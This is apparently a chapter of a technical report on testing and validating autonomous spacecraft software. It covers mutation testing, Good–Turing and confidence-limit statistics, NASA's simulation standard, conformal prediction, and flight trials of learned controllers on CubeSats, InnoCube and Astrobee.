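Mutation testing measures how many deliberately planted faults a set of tests detects, which coverage does not show. Researchers also use it on neural networks, but the following result comes from conventional flight software. *Fuzzing for CPS Mutation Testing* (2023) describes a mathematical library for flight software whose 4,042 tests execute every statement but detected 81.8% of the planted faults. Some of the undetected faults may have been changes that make no difference to the output.

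*Data-driven Mutation Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) reports a larger gap for the ESAIL satellite. The researchers altered the data in messages from its simulated attitude control system. The tests covered nine of the ten message types, but detected only 45 of the 100 alterations they exercised. The tests missed the other 55 because their oracles checked too little. Engineers could have caught 39 by checking more log entries, 14 by checking more of the software's state, and two by reading the content of error messages.

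Tests based on an incomplete list of fault types can still detect faults that are not on the list. *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) describes tests generated for the fault-handling software on the Eu:CROPIS satellite. The tests were designed around three types of fault but detected 52 of 73 planted faults, including many of other types.

But engineers can only delete a constraint that the model contains, not an effect that nobody put there.

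### Estimating the chance of a new type of failure

If engineers run a simulator at random, they can use the failures they have seen to estimate how often new types will appear. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing:

chance that the next run shows a new type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ number of runs

Suppose 12 failure types each appear once in 1,000 runs, while every other observed type appears at least twice. The next run has about a 1.2% chance (12/1,000) of showing a new type.

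This follows from comparing each run with the other 999. For 12 of the 1,000 runs, the type of result appears in no other run. Any of the runs could have come last, so the last one had about a 1.2% chance of showing something new. The chance for run 1,001 is slightly lower, because one more earlier run might already have shown the same type of result.

With a 1.2% chance per run, the probability of at least one new type in the next 100 runs is 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 70%.

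The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The runs are independent and come from the same distribution. Adaptive stress testing and the stunt-driving search break this assumption because they use earlier results to choose the next trial. Fixing a bug partway through also breaks it.
- The simulator draws conditions about as often as they will occur in flight. Otherwise, the 1.2% applies to further simulator runs but not to the mission.
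- Each run shows at most one type of failure. If a run can show several, the formula estimates the average number of new types per run.
- Engineers classify failures consistently. If they divide one common failure into many rare ones, the estimate rises.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas show in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) that the estimate is slightly too high on average, which is the safer direction. But the estimate from a single campaign can still be too low. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects, the estimate after 25 trials was below the true value 47% of the time. They also point out that the estimate gives a cosmetic fault the same weight as a crash.

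Random error can be large too. According to *NOVA* (2026), standard error bounds are of the order of 1/√N for N runs. For 1,000 runs this is about three percentage points, which is more than the 1.2% estimate. A team would need many more runs to get strong assurance about rare failures.

Software testers can often run very large numbers of tests. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applies the method to a program that generated random inputs for an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 execution paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day, it was about 0.8 in a million. The program adapted its inputs to earlier results, which biases the estimate, but Böhme found that the bias shrank as the number of inputs grew.

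He also cautions that the statistics apply only to inputs the generator can produce. A lander simulator without dust will never produce a failure caused by dust, however many times it runs. The Good–Turing estimate can therefore show that a campaign has not exhausted its simulator, but not that the simulator is complete.

The same method can estimate how often a learned component will meet conditions with too little data. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, tested this on data from wearable motion sensors. They divided one data set into 14 activities, then into 44 combinations of activity and sensor tilt, and then into 78 by adding how vigorous the movement was. The share of use that fell in conditions with too few examples rose each time, although the data had not changed. With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell in conditions with fewer than five examples.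 Pal and colleagues calculated these shares from observed frequencies, which give any condition absent from the data a probability of zero, so the results leave out the unseen conditions that the Good–Turing method is meant to estimate.

### Why coverage is still worth measuring

A gap in coverage is much stronger evidence than the absence of one, because it identifies something untested even if the list of items is incomplete. On ESAIL, the one uncovered message type led the researchers to an untested function that set the pulse width of a control signal. They also found 35 gaps in the input ranges. Without the list, the team might have spent the same testing time repeating cases that already worked.

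Coverage also helps when tests are expensive. The stunt-driving search spread its first trials across the parameter ranges, then concentrated on the places where results changed. With 45% fewer trials than the full grid, it found all four combinations of speed and heading that worked reasonably well, and that no trial passed after a half-second wait. Ono and colleagues describe a similar practice in planetary missions, where engineers test representative and extreme cases of fault handling without implying that they have covered everything.

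A written list also gives reviewers something specific to correct. When they find a missing item, the team should add it, even though this lowers the coverage figure until someone writes a test for it. A fixed coverage target gives engineers a reason to leave the item out.

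## Estimating the uncertainty that remains after testing

A team that has filled every gap in its coverage still has to tell the mission how likely the component is to fail. Suppose the software for approaching a dead satellite has passed all its tests. It could still fail in flight, and engineers need different evidence for each source of doubt:

| Source of uncertainty | Example | What engineers can state |
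|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Noise in each camera frame | A failure probability per approach |
| Few tests | Only eight approaches tested | An upper limit on that probability |
| Unknown parameters | How fast the satellite tumbles | A failure probability for each plausible value |
| Simulator error | Simulated glare that is too weak | The difference from measurements, where measurements exist |
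| Distribution shift | Flight images unlike the test images | The conditions in which the other figures hold |

Random variation is aleatory uncertainty. The other four come from lack of knowledge, so more tests or measurements can reduce them.

### What a run of successes shows

Suppose a component has the same probability of failure, p, in every test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

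(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper limit on failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A component that fails almost one time in three would still pass eight tests in a row 5% of the time. A single success, such as the Remora rendezvous, rules out very little. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%, a team needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, or about 4,740 tests if one fails. At the Remote Agent team's pace of ten cases per working day, 3,000 tests would take 300 working days.

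The 95% describes the method. If many teams calculated limits this way, at most 5% would get a limit below their component's true failure probability, p. The 95% does not mean that this particular component's p has a 95% chance of being below the limit. That claim would also require a judgement about p made before the tests.

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. The Remote Agent ran for over 300 hours on the flight system testbed without the deadlock that later stopped it in flight. If failures occur at a constant rate, 300 hours without one put an upper limit on the chance of failure of about 1% per hour, or 21% per day. A deadlock on the first day of flight was therefore compatible with the ground tests, even if the testbed matched the spacecraft perfectly. Similarly, each version of the EO-1 software had to run for a week without failure on the flight testbeds, but this could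 not rule out a rate of nearly three failures a week.

Engineers can easily overcount independent tests. Replaying a simulation with the same random numbers does not add an independent test, and 100 approaches with the same wrong tumble rate count as only one test of the tumble rate. Fixing a bug also changes the component, so strictly speaking, the count starts again from zero.

### Weighting tests by expected use

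The limit applies to flight only if the tests are a random sample of the conditions the component will meet in flight. Tests chosen for coverage are not a random sample, because they deliberately include rare conditions far more often than they occur, so the share that fail is a poor estimate of the failure rate in flight.

Engineers can correct for this by estimating how often each condition will occur:

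failure rate in use = Σ (share of use × failure rate in that condition)

Suppose a team runs 100 simulated approaches for each of three Sun directions:

| Sun direction | Expected share of approaches | Failures in 100 tests | Contribution to failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the camera | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| To the side | 9% | 2 | 0.18% |
| Near the edge of the picture | 1% | 20 | 0.20% |

Of the 300 tests, 7.3% failed, but the failure rate weighted by how often each condition occurs in use is only 0.38%. Most of the uncertainty in the weighted rate comes from the condition with the Sun behind the camera, which accounts for 90% of use. None of the 100 tests in that condition failed, but that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3.0%, which would add 2.7 percentage points to the weighted rate.

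The Remote Agent team could weight the results of its 88 boundary tests well because it had worked out which range of start times each test represented.

Engineers rarely know the shares this well. If the Sun were near the edge of the picture in 5% of approaches instead of 1%, and behind the camera in 86%, the estimate would triple to 1.2%. Tests at the extremes of a condition also do not represent its typical cases. In closed-loop operation, the shares depend partly on the component, since a controller that drifts off course creates conditions that a better one would avoid. Weighting also cannot account for a condition that nobody listed, because that condition has no share and no tests.

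### Carrying unknown inputs through a simulator

Engineers often use Monte Carlo analysis, which tests a system under thousands of random conditions instead of a few hand-picked ones. The result depends on the probability distribution they choose for each input. NASA (2026) warns in its handbook on models and simulations that small samples typically underestimate how much an input varies.

Inputs that vary together also need to be sampled together. Suppose a spacecraft makes two burns of 10 metres per second, each with a typical error of 1%. If the errors are independent, the typical total error is 0.14 metres per second. If both errors come from the same badly measured thruster, the total is 0.2 metres per second.

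Unknown but fixed quantities need separate treatment. Suppose an approach fails if the spacecraft ends more than 2 metres from its target point. Random noise causes an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The satellite's unknown tumble adds a constant offset, which engineers know only to be between 0 and 1 metre. They can separate the two in nested loops:

1. In the outer loop, they choose one value for the offset.
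2. In the inner loop, they run the simulator many times with that offset and fresh noise each time, and calculate the share of failures.
3. They repeat this for other offsets and report the range of results.

| Offset | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 metres | 0.006% |
| 0.5 metres | 0.13% |
| 1 metre | 2.3% |
| Drawn at random between 0 and 1 metre in every run | 0.42% |

The satellite tumbles in only one way, so if its offset is 1 metre, every approach carries a 2.3% risk of failure. That is too high for a mission that allows 1%, even though the 0.42% average in the last row is below this limit. The average also assumes that all offsets in the range are equally likely, which nobody has shown. More simulator runs would make each row more precise but would not reduce the differences between them. If observation of the satellite showed that the offset was under half a metre, the highest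 risk would fall to 0.13%.

NASA advises caution before classifying an uncertainty as aleatory. That classification usually makes the calculation easier, but it can produce very misleading results. Even for wind, an apparently simple case, engineers need years of measurements at one location to get some sense of the variability. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to quantify, and experts may disagree about how large it is.

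### Comparing the simulator with flight data

These probabilities describe the simulator, so engineers need to know how well it matches the real spacecraft. According to the handbook, NASA depends on models more than most industries do because it gets few test flights.

Both the simulator's prediction and the telemetry it is compared with are uncertain. Suppose a simulator predicts a solar-array current of 100 amps, give or take 5, and telemetry gives 108 amps, also give or take 5. The match may look acceptable because the ranges overlap between 103 and 105 amps. But if both are 95% ranges with independent, normally distributed errors, a difference at least this large would occur less than 3% of the time when the true values are equal. NASA accepts overlap as a quick first check but considers statistical tests more reliable. Imprecise data also makes overlap more likely, since a telemetry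 range of plus or minus 50 amps would overlap with almost any simulator's prediction.

Engineers should decide what counts as a good match between a simulator and measurements before they see the results. They often tune a simulator to fit measurements, but the tuned version may fit the cases used for tuning and perform badly on others. NASA therefore recommends keeping some of the measurements back to check it.

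A match at one set of inputs validates the simulator only at that point. Engineers repeat the comparison across a range of inputs to establish the domain of validation, the region where the simulator agrees acceptably with reality. One example in the handbook is a model of the current from the International Space Station's solar arrays, which the station's structure partly shades. The model simplifies the station's shape and largely ignores light reflected from nearby hardware. Engineers compared its predictions with video and telemetry from orbit and found good agreement.

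NASA gives this model the highest rating for validation, which requires comparisons across the whole operating range. The curves in the handbook cover only two arrays for about an hour, so the rating is presumably based on the longer study they come from. A team preparing for an asteroid that no spacecraft has visited has no such record. It can compare the simulator with laboratory tests or flights elsewhere, but must then judge how closely those conditions resemble the asteroid's.

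### What NASA's standard requires

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), known as NASA-STD-7009B, is the current version of rules that the agency first developed after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It contains 43 requirements, which bind a project only if the project's directives adopt them. NASA highly recommends using the standard for critical decisions. Under its main rules on credibility, engineers must:

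- verify and validate the simulation, and record its domain of validation
- attach a warning to any results from outside that domain, with the extent of the departure and its likely consequences
- report the uncertainty in the results as a number, as a description in words, or with a clear statement that neither is available
- describe how they estimated the uncertainty
- warn decision makers about unmet acceptance criteria, broken assumptions and unresolved defects
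- assess five factors in the simulation's development and six in its use, and report the results with any shortfall from the project's own thresholds

NASA illustrates the assessments with levels from 0 to 4. For two of the factors, the levels are roughly as follows:

| Level | Validation | Uncertainty in the results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
| 1 | A sound concept for the stated problem | A description in words of the input uncertainties |
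| 2 | A match with a similar system for some important outputs | Numbers for most sources, each correctly classified as aleatory or epistemic |
| 3 | A match with the real system in a representative environment for all important outputs | Numerical estimates for most outputs, based on all known sources |
| 4 | A match with the real system in its operating environment, for all outputs and the whole operating range | A statistical analysis of all outputs, based on all known sources |

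The standard sets no minimum level, and a project can meet the reporting rule by stating that it has no uncertainty estimate. Even Level 4 includes only known sources of uncertainty. NASA separately recommends, but does not require, that engineers record any significant effects or environments they left out of the analysis.

It also advises against combining the levels for different factors. A simulator with Level 4 for verification and Level 0 for validation should not receive an average of 2, because the equations it solves correctly may not describe the spacecraft.

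The 2026 handbook adds guidance on AI models, including networks that replace slower simulations. Engineers should show that the training data include abnormal conditions, check the data for coincidental patterns and make sure they contain enough noise to prepare the network for noisy inputs. They also need enough data for the confidence the application requires, but have to decide for themselves how much is enough. NASA says that a network trained on a simulator's outputs takes on all the simulator's limitations. Similarly, the rover component that learned its warm-up times from an engineering formula took on the formula's limitations.

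### Whether a network's confidence is justified

Many networks report a confidence with each answer, such as "sand, 90%". A network is well calibrated if its answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at other levels. This differs from NASA's use of "calibration" for tuning a simulator to match measurements. Engineers can group answers by confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

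Suppose a network labels 400 pictures of terrain. It assigns 60% confidence to 300 of its labels, and 180 of those (60%) are correct. It assigns 90% confidence to the other 100, but only 80 are correct, so these labels are wrong twice as often as their confidence implies. The calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all 400 pictures, is only 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 percentage points. Engineers can rescale the confidence using a separate set of labelled pictures, but the correction may fail on pictures that differ from that set.

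Conformal prediction turns a network's estimate into a range with a guaranteed probability of containing the true value. For the software that estimates distance, it could work like this:

1. Engineers set aside 99 images with known distances that they did not use in training.
2. They run the network on these images and sort its errors by size, ignoring whether each estimate was too high or too low.
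3. For a 90% guarantee, they take the 90th smallest error. Suppose it is 0.4 metres.
4. For each new image, they report the network's estimate plus or minus 0.4 metres.

The new image's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99. In general, with n images set aside and an allowed miss rate of α, engineers take the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is

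P(true value is within the range) ≥ 1 − α

This holds for any network and any distribution of errors, but the range is wide for a poor network. Stronger guarantees need more data, and a finite range with a 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 images.

The guarantee is an average over both possible sets of images and conditions. Over many possible sets of 99 images, the chance that a range contains the true value averages 90%, but for one particular set it typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. If eight out of nine images are sunlit, ranges that contain the true value 95% of the time in sunlight and only 50% of the time in shadow still meet the guarantee.

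The method requires exchangeability, which means that the 99 images and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. A new environment breaks this assumption. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and glare in flight doubles their typical size. A range designed to contain the true value 90% of the time would then do so only 59% of the time, and the calculation would not reveal the change. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) makes a similar point about test accuracy, which can overstate future performance because it relies on the assumption that most future data will resemble past data.

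In closed-loop operation, successive images are related, so glare that spoils one will probably spoil the next. A 10% miss rate could therefore mean ten wrong ranges in a row during a 100-image approach, which is more dangerous than ten isolated ones.

Engineers can give more weight to the set-aside images that resemble flight, but only if they know how flight conditions differ from those in the images. Other versions of the method widen the range after each miss, but identifying a miss requires the true distance in flight, which the spacecraft may have no other way to measure. An onboard monitor can check for unfamiliar images, but detecting a change does not restore the guarantee.

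### The limits of reliability testing

Software that lives depend on would need an impossible amount of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take an expected 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Even then, a single failure would give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

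They also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the improvement they see as they fix bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, assuming it handled ten inputs a second. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

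A second, separately written program does not solve the problem. If two distance estimators each fail once in 10,000 landings and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million landings. If dust misleads both, they may fail together almost as often as either fails alone. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates.

Software that makes decisions less often is easier to test. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. But for an onboard planner that makes one plan a day, testing would take about 790 years if each test took a minute, and a person or a program would also have to check every plan.

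Most uncrewed spacecraft do not need a failure probability of one in a billion. A mission that accepts a 1% failure probability needs only 299 successful tests, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely in orbit. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

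Engineers usually have some evidence about a component before they test it, such as a mathematical proof, a record of the same code on earlier missions, or a careful review. Bayesian statistics combines this prior evidence with test results.

Suppose engineers treat their prior evidence as equivalent to 1,000 successful tests. That evidence alone gives a 95% upper limit of 0.299% on the probability of failure, and eight more successes lower the limit to 0.297%. Almost all the confidence comes from the prior evidence, so reviewers should mainly ask whether it is equivalent to 1,000 tests. A flight record from a different spacecraft may count for far fewer.

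Another approach starts with the probability that the software has no faults at all. Suppose a proof and a review justify 90% confidence in this, and otherwise the software fails with some unknown probability p. After n successes, the chance that the next use fails is

0.1 × p × (1 − p)ⁿ ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ)

After 1,000 successes, the probability that the next use fails is at most about 0.004%, whatever the value of p, because a high p would almost certainly have caused a failure during testing and a low p makes failure on the next use unlikely. This figure is an average probability, not an upper limit, but it is far below the 0.3% limit that 1,000 tests give without prior evidence. Reaching one in a billion would still take about 39 million successes.

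This argument suits simple software, such as the rules in a safety cage, which engineers might be able to write without a fault. It is much less convincing for a network that already misclassifies some of its test images. The 90% is also a judgement, and a proof supports it only if its assumptions hold in flight.

Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. A team that only follows a standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk when it could have quantified reliability.

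### Why there is no single figure

Probability theory does offer a simple way to combine the pieces:

chance of failure ≤ chance of failure in the tested conditions + chance of meeting other conditions

Suppose 3,000 representative tests give a limit of 0.1% for the first term, and 2% of approaches will involve conditions that the tests did not represent. The chance of failure is then at most 2.1%, nearly all of it from the second term. If the 2% should have been 10%, the limit rises to 10.1%.

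Engineers have no agreed way to obtain the second term for a poorly known environment. The Good–Turing estimate can indicate how often new types of failure will appear in a simulator, but it does not cover conditions the simulator lacks. The first term is also uncertain, because the simulator may be wrong where engineers have no measurements to check it against. To account for this, they would need the probability of each possible error. Experts can estimate these probabilities, but they may disagree, and no data can resolve the disagreement until the spacecraft arrives.

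The results also have different meanings. A 95% upper limit describes how often a statistical method succeeds, a range of failure probabilities reflects an unknown parameter, and a conformal guarantee is an average over similar images. Adding or multiplying them does not give a valid probability without further assumptions.

Schumann and He found the same gap in requirements. They judged whether engineers could write, analyse and test suitable requirements for each of several features of autonomous systems. They concluded that requirements for complex tasks and for monitoring the spacecraft's health could be analysed and tested, at least to a limited degree, but they entered question marks for unknown environments. No set of tests can properly check one of their examples, a requirement that the battery voltage stay above 10 volts "in all unforeseen circumstances".

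Until there is an agreed method, engineers can report each source separately. For the approach to the dead satellite, they might write:

- In the simulator, the probability of failure is between 0.006% and 2.3%, depending on the offset caused by the satellite's tumble.
- The simulator agrees with measurements at distances over 50 metres. No measurements exist closer in.
- The 90% ranges for distance apply to images like those in the test set, which had no strong glare.

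A mission manager cannot compare this directly with a 1% limit on failure, but can see which observations to make before the final approach.

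## Tests on flight hardware and in orbit

The failure probabilities in such a statement come from a simulator. Engineers can check the simulator by replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages, starting with the flight computer and ending with the whole spacecraft in orbit. Each stage can reveal effects that nobody modelled. But flight hardware is scarce and usually runs in real time, so engineers can run fewer tests as the tests become more realistic.

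*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* describes six stages. The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit research organisation, led the study, and its team took a learned component through five of the stages.

### What each stage adds

| Stage | What is real | What it adds | Tests in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Only the component's own software | Many conditions, including rare combinations | Thousands |
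| Detailed simulation | Only the component's own software | Effects such as actuator limits, and conflicts between subsystems | Number not given |
| Flight processor in the loop | The computer | Timing, and messages to and from other software | 10 |
| Flight hardware in the loop | The computer, control electronics, and some actuators or sensors | The response of real devices to commands | 8 |
| Robotic emulation | Physical motion, often with a real camera | Real disturbances, real images, contact between vehicles | None |
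| Orbit | Everything | The real environment | One reported scenario |

A simple simulation uses textbook equations of motion, so engineers can run it thousands of times to search for failures. In a processor test, the component runs on the flight computer while a simulator on another machine calculates how the spacecraft would respond. The simulator sends the result back in the format of real telemetry, so the component's outputs affect its later inputs.

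In a hardware test, commands also pass through the electronics that drive the reaction wheels. The wheels sit inside the spacecraft, and when one spins faster, the spacecraft turns the other way. On the bench the spacecraft does not turn, so the simulator still has to supply its motion.

In robotic emulation, robotic arms or drones can follow a spacecraft's path on a reduced scale, while air bearings and granite tables let a test vehicle glide with little friction. If one metre in the laboratory represents a kilometre in space, a one-centimetre error by a robotic arm becomes a ten-metre error. A set-up at this scale tests how well software copes with noise during a distant approach. But the last ten metres before docking shrink to one centimetre, the size of the arm's error, so engineers need another set-up for them.

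The more realistic test stages cannot cover the operating domain on their own. Even the nine-test set that covers every pair of values for four parameters is larger than the team's eight hardware tests. Engineers can instead use hardware tests to check the simulator, by repeating selected simulated cases and comparing the results.

### A pointing network on a CubeSat

The Aerospace team tested a neural network on a 6U CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a large shoebox. The network had to keep a sensor pointing within 30° of a required direction and at least 45° away from the Sun. The required direction turned as the satellite circled the Earth, so the Sun's position relative to that direction kept changing. The network chose each direction the satellite should point in next, called a waypoint, and the attitude control system turned the satellite.

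The team trained the network by reinforcement learning in a simple simulation. It used the same simulation to test combinations of conditions and to search for likely failures, then moved to a more detailed model of the satellite. It skipped robotic emulation, mainly because the network did not process images or other raw sensor data.

The processor tests revealed two faults. The network issued waypoints too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and the software calculated the waypoint commands incorrectly. Neither fault seems specific to the processor. They may have appeared at this stage because the network was exchanging messages with other flight software for the first time. The team fixed both and repeated the tests, so some of the ten processor runs tested a version that never flew. Even eight hardware tests without a failure could not rule out a failure rate as high as 31%.

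In orbit, the network followed the required direction until the Sun came near that direction, then turned the sensor away. The simulated attitude was usually within 5° of the real one. The differences were largest while the satellite settled after big turns.

The team produced the ground results in this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting state. *A Practical Framework* gives a good reason for this, which is that nobody can know that state precisely days or weeks ahead. The comparison fairly tests whether the simulators reproduce the motion from a known start, but it is weaker support for the paper's conclusion that ground tests "can accurately predict on-orbit behavior". To test a prediction, the team could simulate many possible starting states before the flight, record the range of results and check whether the flight falls within it.

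About 1,250 seconds into the test, the satellite exceeded its 30° pointing limit, although it kept pointing at least 45° from the Sun. This may not have been an error by the network. If the Sun was less than 15° from the required direction, no direction could satisfy both limits, and turning away was the right choice. Otherwise, a better controller might have satisfied both.

### What the watchdog predicted

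The team also tested BetterNet on the satellite data. This monitor uses the activity of the network's neurons to estimate the probability of meeting both pointing requirements. Engineers had fitted it to detailed simulations, and it also calculates an outlier score that rises when conditions differ from those simulations.

The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite broke the pointing limit, which would have been enough time to switch to another controller. But a simpler method might have given as much warning, because the Sun's path is easy to calculate in advance and, in a low orbit, the Sun can move by up to about 23° relative to the required direction in six minutes. A harder test would be a failure that can't be predicted from geometry alone, such as one caused by a weakening reaction wheel.

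Engineers also cannot estimate a false alarm rate from one correct warning. They need many runs in which the network performs well, and they must decide beforehand how far the prediction has to fall to count as a warning. The outlier score stayed low throughout, which suggests that the flight resembled the simulations. The flight therefore did not test whether BetterNet can recognise unfamiliar conditions.

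The study defers the performance results for its guardrails (the runtime assurance) to a later publication. It attributes the avoidance of the Sun to the network, but without those results, readers cannot tell whether a guardrail changed any of the commands.

This flight demonstrated that the component can do its job in one set of conditions. Validating it would require a stated operating domain, pass criteria fixed in advance and enough tests to represent that domain. The domain would include other required directions, Sun positions and starting rotations, as well as faults. The team had not yet introduced faults into its hardware tests.

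### The Würzburg attitude controller

A network on the German satellite InnoCube had more direct control, setting the torque of each reaction wheel once a second. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) describe how a team at the University of Würzburg trained it entirely in a simulator, which they had already improved using telemetry from InnoCube. To prepare the network for errors in the simulator, they varied the satellite's moment of inertia about each axis by up to 15%, along with its orbit, sensor noise and magnetic disturbances.

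On 30 October 2025, the network turned the satellite to its target and settled within 1° on all three axes after 114 seconds. The team then retrained it to respect tighter safety limits and flew two sets of manoeuvres in December. All 13 settled within 1°, but usually more slowly than in simulation:

| Manoeuvres | Settling time in simulation | Settling time in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Set of seven | 14–38 seconds, average 34 | 44–96 seconds, average 66 |
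| Set of six | 26–96 seconds, average 50 | 52–124 seconds, average 87 |

The real reaction wheels behaved in ways the simulator did not include. They sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on, and at low speeds they could go several seconds without responding to commands. One speed reading jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute although the satellite's motion did not change. The network still reached its target, which is good evidence that it tolerates some unmodelled effects. In another December test, it handled a delayed start and an initial rotation of 6.2° per second, above the 5° per second used in its final training.

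The 1° accuracy is relative to the satellite's own estimate of its attitude. InnoCube has no star tracker to measure its attitude precisely, so the team gave the software an assumed starting attitude and calculated every later one from gyroscope readings. This isolates the controller's performance from most navigation errors, but it hides slow drift. With an uncorrected gyroscope error of 0.02° per second, about what the simulator assumed for one axis, the real satellite would turn 1.2° a minute while the data showed it holding still.

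Flight restrictions also narrowed the tests. The original network had a second part that controlled magnetorquers, coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field and can slow the reaction wheels. Testing it would have taken more than 2,000 seconds (about 33 minutes). Ground contacts lasted at most about 12 minutes, and the later unsupervised experiments could last no more than 15, so the team flew only the part that controls the wheels. The results provide little evidence about continuous operation, during which the wheels may build up too much speed.

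A safety cage would have switched the network off if, for example, the satellite had turned faster than 20° per second. It never intervened during the flights, so there were no false interventions, but the flights did not show whether it would stop a faulty network in time.

InnoCube's conventional controller settled within 1° in only five of 13 comparable manoeuvres. Djebko and colleagues do not present this as a direct comparison, because the mission never needed such accuracy. Its strictest requirement is to point a reflector at a ground station to within 17°. Validating the network for this would require tests in which it tracks a moving target while the satellite's true direction is measured independently. The tests would also need to be more varied. Even 13 independent successes would leave an upper limit of about 21% on the failure rate, and seven of these manoeuvres were the same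 120° turn.

The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025), published before the December manoeuvres, describes the October flight as a successful test. Even that first flight counts as on-orbit validation under Lu and colleagues' definition, but the definition does not cover whether the controller meets a mission's needs.

### A failed docking on the space station

Five months before the InnoCube flight, the US Naval Research Laboratory tested a learned controller on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres wide that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) named the experiment APIARY and report simulations, tests on a granite table and about seven minutes of testing on the station.

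The granite table let the team check that the network ran on the robot's computer and could control its real fans. But a robot on a table can only slide in two directions and turn about a vertical axis, so the other three kinds of motion had their first physical test in orbit. In simulation and on the table, the learned controller drifted sideways and turned more than the standard controller, though on the table it stayed within the robot's limits for success.

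It was also less accurate than the standard controller when leaving its dock on the station. However, Chapin and colleagues compared the real flight with an ideal simulation of the standard controller, which may exaggerate the difference.

The robot attempted eight manoeuvres on 27 May 2025. During the first docking attempt, its position error exceeded a set limit, so the software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator ordered a second attempt, and the robot docked successfully while its communications link was down. The team could not determine why the first attempt failed but suspected an error in the robot's estimate of its position.

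The failed docking was a real test of the fallback, which the InnoCube flights had not provided. The fallback worked once, in air and at low speed, with a standard controller that could hold position. A spacecraft near another satellite may need to move away instead of holding position.

Chapin and colleagues call the work both a "flight validation" and a proof of concept. The second term fits the evidence better, because one success in two docking attempts is compatible with almost any failure rate. Validation would require many more attempts, and preferably an explanation of why one of the two failed.

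### Company demonstrations

In August 2026, Shield AI (2026) announced the first orbital flight of Hivemind, software it had previously used to pilot aircraft. Hivemind ran on a NOVI Space satellite. Military Periscope's *Shield AI and Sedaro Test Artificial Intelligence on NOVI Satellite* (2026) reports that it executed 189 commands in 24 hours while leading a six-satellite constellation. The commands managed images, spacecraft health and pointing.

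The companies called this a demonstration, but the trade publication SatNews used "validate" in its title, *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026). "Demonstration" fits these figures better, because they show that the software issued a command about every eight minutes but not how many commands were right. To validate the software, engineers would need an oracle for each type of command and a required success rate.

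Related tests with simulation software from Sedaro, another partner, produced a figure closer to a mission result. They raised the success rate for starting contacts through the Iridium satellite network by eight percentage points. How much this matters depends on the number of attempts. For example, a rise from 80 successes in 100 attempts to 88 in another 100 could easily be due to chance.

In a July 2025 test with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the CogniSAT-6 satellite tilted forward to photograph the ground 500 kilometres ahead, decided on board what was worth imaging and turned back in time to photograph it, according to Ubotica, one of the companies behind the satellite. At orbital speed, that distance leaves a little over a minute for the whole sequence.

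Validating this ability would require comparing the satellite with one that follows a fixed schedule, for example by the share of images free of cloud. Engineers would also need to check the scenes that the software rejected, because if the satellite never photographs them from above, nobody can tell how many would have been useful. The satellite could photograph a random sample of rejected scenes, though this would use some observing time.

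### How readiness levels grade the evidence

NASA has long graded the maturity of space technology on a scale from 1 to 9. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, adapted this scale to autonomy for a partnership of the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office. They grade readiness on four aspects: evidence of correct performance, realism of the setting, maturity of the software, and how well operators can work with it. A separate scale grades trust. The upper levels, in shortened form, are:

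| Level | Evidence of performance and setting | Who finds the performance acceptable and understandable |
|---|---|---|
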